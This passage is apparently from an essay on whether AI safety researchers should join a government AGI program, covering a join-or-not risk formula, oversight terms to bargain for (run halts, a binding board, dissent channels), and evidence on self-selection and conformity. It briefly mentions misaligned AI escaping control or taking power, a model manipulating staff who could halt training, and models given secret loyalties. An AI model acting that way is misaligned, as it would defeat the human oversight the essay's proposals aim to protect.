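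The conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of such a disaster below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks it more likely might accept more concentrated power in return for fewer projects that could go wrong. If each of five projects carried an independent 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23 percent. This calculation probably exaggerates the benefit of a merger, because labs copy each other's methods and so share many risks, and because a single project might be more reckless than any of the five.

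Concentrated power could also increase the danger from AI itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize a country would have to trust the AI, because they couldn't easily use other humans to control it. Misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those their makers intended, could then take power for themselves.

One researcher will rarely decide whether the government merges the labs. But a program needs staff, so each person who joins makes it a little more practical. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad single project matters much more than the difference between one project and several. A recruit should therefore care a great deal about the program's rules.

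### A test for one person

A simple formula can help a researcher weigh these arguments. It measures risk in any convenient unit, such as one-in-a-million chances of a catastrophe:

- *b* is the risk that the person's safety work would remove inside the program.
- *s* is the risk that their help would add, for instance by speeding the program up, lending it credibility or concentrating power.
- *o* is the risk they could remove by working outside.
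- *q* is the chance that an equally cautious person would otherwise take the post.
- *r* is the chance that an equally able person would otherwise take it.

They should join if

b(1 − q) − s(1 − r) > o

Joining removes only b(1 − q) of risk, because an equally cautious person might have taken the post and done the same safety work. It adds only s(1 − r) of risk, because an equally able person might have taken the post and moved the program just as fast.

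Suppose b is 5, s is 6, o is 2 and q is 0.2. The table shows how the answer changes with r.

| Chance of an equally able replacement (r) | Left side of the formula | Compared with 2 for working outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 | Better to join |
| 0.67 | 2.0 | No difference |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Better to stay outside |
| 0 | −2.0 | Joining does net harm |

The scarcer the skill, the more harm joining can do. An engineer who is one of the few able to keep a very large training run stable might speed the program up considerably. A specialist in testing models might be just as rare but add much less risk. With s at 1 and r at 0.4, the left side would be 3.4, and joining would clearly be worthwhile.

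80,000 Hours doubts that people should rely much on the argument that someone else would do the job. An offer is some evidence that the person who receives it is better than the next candidate. When an employer is short of talent, a new recruit adds to the staff without displacing anyone. In that case q and r are both zero, and the test becomes b − s > o. With the numbers above, b − s is −1, so the researcher should stay out. A state program that had trouble recruiting would probably be close to this case.

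For lab employees, o may be unusually high now. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon." The page doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that AI is taking over more of their work. If so, people who want to influence a state program would also do better to bargain while the program still needs them.

Nobody can measure b or s, and someone who wants the job will be tempted to choose values that favor joining. The test also ignores what the displaced candidate does next, who might do excellent safety work or speed up development at another lab. If 30 cautious researchers each assume that somebody else would take the post if they declined, all 30 may join and speed the program up far more than any of them expected. They would do better to apply the test to the whole group.

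The formula also treats the choice as final. A researcher might accomplish little for three years and then prevent a disaster in one afternoon. Someone who joins and later leaves may be less useful outside than before, because there are things they can no longer discuss. Some people think it is wrong to help build something dangerous, no matter who would build it instead. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case for avoiding work that one believes is harmful overall.

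Some government jobs would add very little risk. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate project at a national laboratory to develop ways of checking whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. The project could operate outside the core program, with less stringent clearances, and work with other countries. It might make it easier for both the United States and China to stop.

### What to ask for before joining

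A recruit can try to raise b and lower s by bargaining over the program's rules. The people who could do the most harm by joining are also the hardest to replace, so they have the most leverage. A group of researchers whom the program badly needs might get Congress to pass a law, which one person can't do.

Researchers who worry about AI risk could ask for the right to stop a training run, much as Toyota lets assembly-line workers pull a cord to stop production. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a run through a designated contact, who would be harder for the model to manipulate because they would not interact with it. Continuing the pause beyond about an hour would require approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the program's board. A saboteur could abuse this power, but the approval requirement would limit the damage. A bigger danger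 is that managers would punish people for using it, so every halt should be reported automatically to someone outside the managers' control. Secrecy would pose little obstacle because the whole process happens inside the program.

Researchers who worry about AI risk might have more reason to join if a board could overrule the program's leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian-led board of technical experts and to require a supermajority vote before a model passes each checkpoint. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a weaker existing example, because the Energy Department must answer its recommendations but need not accept them. The Senate must confirm its members, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. An AGI board could use the same appointment rules but have binding authority. Its decisions might be secret, but the law creating it could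 be public, so researchers could check that the law had passed before they resigned from a lab.

An honest board would probably cause long delays. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, when the plan appeared. A president who had started the program to beat China might then try to replace the board's members with more agreeable ones. Staggered terms would slow this down but not prevent it.

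Staff who disagree with a decision should also get an answer. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel of three reviews a formal technical dissent, ideally with members who have relevant expertise and come from outside the dissenter's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a representative present the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. Anonymity would be harder to keep in a compartmented program, where perhaps eight people know enough to raise a particular objection and their manager can guess who did.

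If the internal process failed, staff would need someone outside the program to tell. A special inspector general with AI expertise could have clearance for every compartment and a legal duty to report to selected members of Congress. Existing law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", which could be hard to prove before an AI disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The program might still retaliate by revoking the person's clearance, so contracts should guarantee pay while the inspector general investigates.

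Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves the concentration of power out of the plan, so worried researchers would need to ask for more. Auditors from several institutions could check models for secret loyalties, which would make it harder for one corrupt official to hide them. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to initial training and safety tests, and requiring it to share nearly state-of-the-art models with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. The sharing rule would be easier to enforce under secrecy than most rules because the companies would notice if the models stopped arriving, though they might not notice if the program kept a much better one for itself.

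A recruit also needs to be able to leave. 80,000 Hours advises people at AI companies to avoid becoming financially or psychologically dependent on their jobs. This advice matters more in a state program, where resignation may be the only protest the rules allow. Recruits can prepare by saving money and by writing down, before they join, which events would justify quitting.

The public would learn nothing from a resignation that the program kept secret. The program could agree, before anyone joined, to let departing staff publish one short statement saying whether they left over safety or an abuse of power. The inspector general could publish the number of emergency halts, formal dissents and safety resignations each quarter. Ten safety resignations in one quarter would be a serious warning, and the number would reveal nothing about how to build the model. Officials might try to suppress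 the figures, but if the law set a publication date, Congress would at least know when they were late.

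## Who would end up on the staff, and what would that change?

If researchers turn down a state AGI program because they think it is dangerous, the people who staff it will worry less about the danger than the field as a whole does. This can happen even if no manager asks applicants about their views on safety. Economists call this self-selection, which means that the terms of a job determine which kinds of people apply, accept and stay.

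### Where cautious people drop out

Suppose 1,000 researchers could do the work and 400 of them are cautious, meaning they would delay a model if its safety tests were ambiguous. The table shows both groups at each of four stages. The percentages in brackets are invented.

| Stage | Cautious | Others | Cautious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could do the work | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Apply | 100 (25%) | 300 (50%) | 25% |
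| Get a clearance | 80 (80%) | 240 (80%) | 25% |
| Accept the job | 40 (50%) | 180 (75%) | 18% |
| Stay after a dispute over safety | 20 (50%) | 162 (90%) | 11% |

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 researchers in a field are cautious. If 10 percent of them and 30 percent of the others join the program, 40 of its 220 staff are cautious. Managers then overrule a safety objection, and half of the cautious staff and a tenth of the others leave. Cautious researchers now make up about a ninth of the staff, compared with two-fifths of the field, although nobody rejected or dismissed them for their views.

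The mix of staff depends on how much more willing one group is to join than the other. If only 1 percent of the cautious researchers and 3 percent of the others joined, the cautious researchers would still make up 18 percent of the staff. A bigger recruiting budget that doubled both rates wouldn't change that share.

The clearance stage is neutral in this example, but it might not be in practice. If investigators approved only half of the cautious applicants, perhaps because more of them were foreign or had signed open letters against the government, 25 would join and their share of the staff would fall to 12 percent.

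Cautious researchers could also be more likely to join than others. Worry about AI drew Irving to AISI, and a program with strong stopping rules might appeal most to people like him. In the same example, if 30 percent of the cautious and 10 percent of the others joined, the cautious would be two-thirds of the staff. Nobody has measured these rates for AI researchers, so the best evidence on how job terms change who joins comes from very different jobs.

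### Better terms in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda

Governments often worry that good pay will attract people who care only about pay. Mexico's federal government tested this in 2011 while hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The program randomly assigned a monthly salary of 5,000 pesos to 65 recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos to 41 others (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013, *Strengthening State Capabilities*). Applicants then sat a three-hour exam covering reasoning, personality and public service motivation.

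The higher salary attracted more capable applicants, who scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the reasoning test and had earned roughly 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs. They also scored higher on public service motivation, so the government did not have to choose between ability and commitment. Dal Bó and colleagues think the two may be correlated in the population, in which case a salary that attracts one also attracts the other. They measured motivation with a questionnaire, and applicants for a government job have a reason to sound civic-minded, but that reason was the same at both salaries.

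Zambia's government varied the career prospects it advertised instead of the pay. In 2010 it was recruiting two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. Posters in half of the 48 districts read "boost your career", and those in the other half read "Want to serve your community?" In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tracked the recruits on the job. Everyone hired trained together for a year and heard the same facts about promotion, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied.

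The average applicant in the career districts had better exam results and seemed slightly less devoted to the community, though the second difference could be chance. There was no such gap in devotion among the strongest applicants, and the hiring panels mostly chose from that group. Recruits from the career districts made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of young children who were underweight fell by a quarter in the places they served.

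Ashraf and colleagues explain this by noting that a very capable person could earn more elsewhere, so anyone that capable who still applies to be a village health worker must care a lot about the village. The same reasoning should apply to someone who leaves a frontier lab for a government salary. But taking a big pay cut shows only that the person wants something badly. A recruiter can't tell from it whether they want, for example, to prevent a disaster, beat China, or be present when somebody builds the first AGI.

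In Uganda, the large nonprofit BRAC was recruiting women to visit households in their own villages, give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. They would earn money by selling soap, salt and other goods on the side. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that advertising higher earnings drew more applicants but put off the most socially motivated, the kind of people who stayed longer and performed better in the job.

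Deserranno's 2015 thesis, *Essays in Development Economics*, describes how recruiters in 315 villages handed out leaflets that each truthfully stated the highest, average or lowest monthly earnings of existing workers (200,000, 30,000 or 7,000 shillings). Women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply where the leaflet gave the highest figure as where it gave the lowest, while those who had volunteered were 36 percent less likely. When Deserranno later let the recruits donate privately to a health charity, those from villages shown the highest figure gave 55 percent less.

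Recruits from the high-pay villages were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some probably quit because they earned less than they had expected. But the gap shrank by 40 percent after accounting for recruits' social motivation, so the mix of recruits seems to explain a good part of it. BRAC has since changed its recruiting to stress that the role is voluntary, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

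Deserranno suggests that the results differ because of what applicants already knew. People in Mexico and Zambia were applying for salaried jobs with a government they had dealt with all their lives, so better terms made the job more attractive without changing what they thought it was. The Ugandan villagers had never seen BRAC or this job, which was part health care and part shopkeeping, so they treated the pay as a clue to which part mattered. The Ugandan candidates also had fairly similar schooling, so high pay was less likely to attract unusually able people.

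A state AGI program would be more like BRAC's job, because it would be new and its purpose would be open to interpretation. Researchers would look for clues in the terms of the offer. They might take huge signing bonuses as a sign that the program was just another company in the race. A recruiter who talked mainly about chips would probably attract people who want to train the biggest model. Offering every engineer the right to halt a training run would attract different people, even at the same salary.

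All three experiments concern local jobs that paid a few hundred dollars a month or less. They measured concern for other people, which is different from caution about a dangerous technology. Someone can want very much to help humanity and be certain that building AGI as fast as possible is the way to do it.

### Secure jobs and cautious people

Government has a reputation for attracting people who avoid risk, which might seem reassuring in a program that could cause a catastrophe. Some evidence supports this reputation. *Public Sector Employees* (Buurman, Delfgaauw and colleagues, 2012) used a Dutch survey from 2000 that rewarded about 2,660 employees for taking part. Each could choose a gift certificate, a lottery ticket or a donation to charity, all worth 25 guilders (about 11 euros). Public employees were about seven percentage points less likely to choose the lottery ticket than comparable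 people in private firms.

This is a real choice rather than a stated opinion, but it concerns 11 euros of one's own money. A researcher deciding whether to continue with a possibly unsafe model would mostly be risking other people's lives. Someone who values a steady salary might even be worse at that decision, because keeping quiet and letting the work go on could be safest for their career. By contrast, an engineer who gives up millions in shares to do safety work is taking a large financial risk because they are cautious about AI.

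People new to public employment were more likely than their private-sector counterparts to choose the charity option, but the difference disappeared with years of service and then reversed. Feeling underpaid cut the donation rate by about 15 percentage points among public employees, compared with 5 or 6 in private firms. Buurman and colleagues think many public employees felt they were already giving enough at work. If so, idealists who accepted low pay to join an AGI program might be less willing after a few years to do anything extra, such as spending a month documenting an objection nobody had asked for.

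### Who stayed at Los Alamos

After Japan surrendered, the staff of Los Alamos had to decide whether to keep building bombs. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official record of the laboratory's first postwar year and a half, reports three opinions about its future. Some people wanted to turn the laboratory into a monument, some wanted only peaceful research there, and others thought the country still needed it to design and make weapons.

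The staff at Los Alamos fell from 3,000 at its wartime peak to around 1,000, according to Atomic Archive's *After Trinity*, which reproduces the laboratory's own history. Oppenheimer, Bethe and Fermi went back to their universities. Some people left for reasons of conscience, but universities were also offering large salaries, families were tired of army rule, and in February 1946 the town's water pipes froze for weeks. Much of the decline was demobilization. The laboratory had to replace about 1,600 enlisted men as the army discharged them, and many technicians drafted out of college wanted to finish their degrees, as Y-12's *Nuclear testing continues* notes.

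Norris Bradbury, the new director, believed the country would continue to need nuclear weapons. In May 1946 he announced that from September the laboratory would stop paying the fare home for people who left. Those who had been putting off the decision to stay or leave then made it. Truslow and Smith wrote that people who stayed "were by that act committed to working for the success of the project." Bradbury also had to offer extra pay to get people to work on the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini, partly because the work was overseas and partly because scientists disliked the tests.

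Those who stayed and others who joined them built the laboratory back up to 3,000 employees by 1954 and developed the hydrogen bomb, according to Los Alamos Science (1983). Oppenheimer had opposed a crash program to build that bomb, but by then he was an outside adviser. No count exists of how many people left for each reason, so we can't conclude that the doubters were the ones who left. Still, any doubters who left only for practical reasons, such as the frozen pipes, were no longer there to raise their doubts when the laboratory discussed the next weapon.

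### What the work does to people who stay

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson was an antinuclear protester before he studied the scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. He spent two and a half years there, according to *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), MIT Technology Review's review of his book *Nuclear Rites*. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that more of the scientists were liberal than conservative, and that some had protested against the Vietnam War. He had expected them to be right-wing Republicans. MIT News reported that three-quarters of the weapons scientists were active Christians.

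Party politics had little effect on who went into weapons work. Attitudes toward the bomb may have mattered more, since a liberal who found nuclear weapons unbearable would not have applied. Other employees seem to have thought little about the weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the weapons laboratories, quotes an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement. He thought most people had taken their jobs, as he had, because they needed work and the pay was good.

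Gusterson put more weight on what happened after people arrived. He wrote that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements" to serve nuclear deterrence. According to Yee's (1998) review of *Nuclear Rites*, Gusterson described getting a clearance as a rite of passage. Gusterson also argued that taking part in nuclear tests made scientists feel in control of the weapons and more confident that deterrence would work. Safety tests of AI models might have the same effect on the people who run them, making each new model less frightening as more models pass, even if the tests are poor.

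Sociologists call it socialization when people take on the beliefs and habits of a group they have joined. It is easy to confuse with selection, because both produce a staff that thinks alike. Suppose a program starts with 40 cautious researchers and has only 20 cautious ones three years later. Half may have quit, or all 40 may have stayed and half stopped worrying. Gusterson met his scientists after they had joined, so he had to rely on their memories of their earlier views. The Dutch survey has a similar weakness, since it questioned everyone only once and the generous people could already have left.

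Following the same people over time gives better evidence. Buurman and colleagues cite a study that surveyed new Flemish teachers repeatedly and found them slightly less altruistic and more concerned with pay and recognition after two years. An AGI program could survey recruits anonymously in their first week about what test results would make them stop a training run, and repeat the survey each year. If newcomers started out much less worried than other researchers, the program would need to change its terms or recruit elsewhere. If they arrived worried and became relaxed, it could rotate staff out to universities for a year or have newcomers review veterans' decisions. The newcomers' worries might be mistaken, though, and the veterans might have relaxed because they had learned something.

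### Dissent in a like-minded staff

Cautious researchers would win about 35 percent of disputes on the random three-person panels in the earlier example if they made up 40 percent of the staff, but only about 3 percent if their share fell to 11 percent. Their influence falls faster than their numbers because a cautious researcher who is alone on a panel is outvoted.

People who disagree with a group are also less likely to say so when no one else does. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. His subjects went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, they went along a quarter as often. Ambiguous safety results are much harder to judge than the length of a line, so the pressure to conform is probably stronger there.

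The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how a technical staff can get used to a danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA and its contractor had seen damage to the rocket's seals on earlier flights, and that each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. So a staff needs worried people to raise objections, but they aren't enough if nobody has to listen to them.

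An unlawful order tests staff differently, because they may know that it is wrong. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 26 of 40 people obeyed instructions to give apparently severe electric shocks to the end. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 did. Some of Milgram's subjects may have guessed that the shocks were fake, but the contrast suggests that people are more likely to refuse when they see others refuse. If a program's terms drove away the two people most likely to refuse, many others who would have followed their example might obey.

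Leaders can also keep asking until someone agrees to carry out an order. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the third official in line carried out the order. The resignations were front-page news the next morning, though, and helped turn Congress against Nixon. In a secret program, the president might find someone willing without anyone outside the program learning that others had refused.

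### The case for commitment and discipline

Many people with experience of dangerous machinery would draw the opposite lesson. They would rather have a reactor crew that follows the procedure every time than one that debates it. Hyman Rickover, who built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, interviewed officer candidates himself, drilled them relentlessly and rejected anyone he thought careless. The navy says it has run reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident.

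Commitment has other advantages. A staff that believes in the program is less likely to walk out halfway through a training run or leak the model's weights in protest. People who stay for years remember why a safeguard exists. A researcher who is sure the program is wrong could sabotage it, which might be more dangerous than letting it continue. Disciplined people can still refuse orders. American soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal ones, and officers trained to be loyal to the Constitution might resist them better than engineers who had never thought about the question.

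This argument is strong for tasks that people already know how to do safely. Rickover's crews had a well-understood reactor and a manual. Nobody has a manual for a model much smarter than its operators, so even a perfectly disciplined staff could carry out the wrong procedure. Rickover himself wanted people who would report bad news, and his system let them report it directly to him.

A program could use both kinds of people. The team that guards the weights and runs the computers should probably follow rules strictly. The team that decides whether a model is safe needs members who disagree, including some who think the whole project is too cautious, because a panel of only worried people could also miss things. Keeping such a review team together would be harder than assembling it. Its most skeptical members would be the most likely to leave after losing an argument, and managers would be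 tempted to replace them with people who are easier to work with.

### When AI does more of the research

All of this assumes that the program needs a large staff, which is becoming less certain. In September 2026 Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). People may still take part in the work that AI leads, and a lab may use AI to attempt more research instead of hiring fewer researchers. But a government that wanted a fixed result could use AI to reach it with fewer researchers.

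Suppose a program has 300 researchers and needs at least 180 to keep going. If 121 refused to continue, the work would stop. The table shows how the number of refusals needed to stop it rises as AI takes over more of the work the 180 would have done.

| Share of the work AI does | People still needed | Refusals needed to stop the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 121 |
| 25% | 135 | 166 |
| 50% | 90 | 211 |
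| 75% | 45 | 256 |
| 90% | 18 | 283 |

At 90 percent, almost everyone would have to refuse. In the table, all researchers are interchangeable, but in reality they aren't. If only two people understood how to keep the model under control, they could stop the program by themselves at any stage. But leaders who expected trouble would have good reason to make sure nobody was in that position, and AI that can explain and rewrite a colleague's code would make this easier.

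A program that needs fewer people can also more easily select those who agree with it. In the example at the start, 180 researchers who weren't cautious were willing to join. A program that needed only 18 could choose the most loyal tenth instead of having to take all 180. Paying those 18 people $1.5 million each a year would cost $27 million, less than Argonne's Genesis award, so the pay gap that now limits a state program would hardly matter.

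The AI systems themselves might refuse unlawful orders if their developers trained them to. Refusal would then depend on training decisions instead of the consciences of several hundred researchers, and a handful of people could secretly reverse those decisions. Congress could require approval from a minimum number of people at separate institutions before anyone changed how a model responds to orders.
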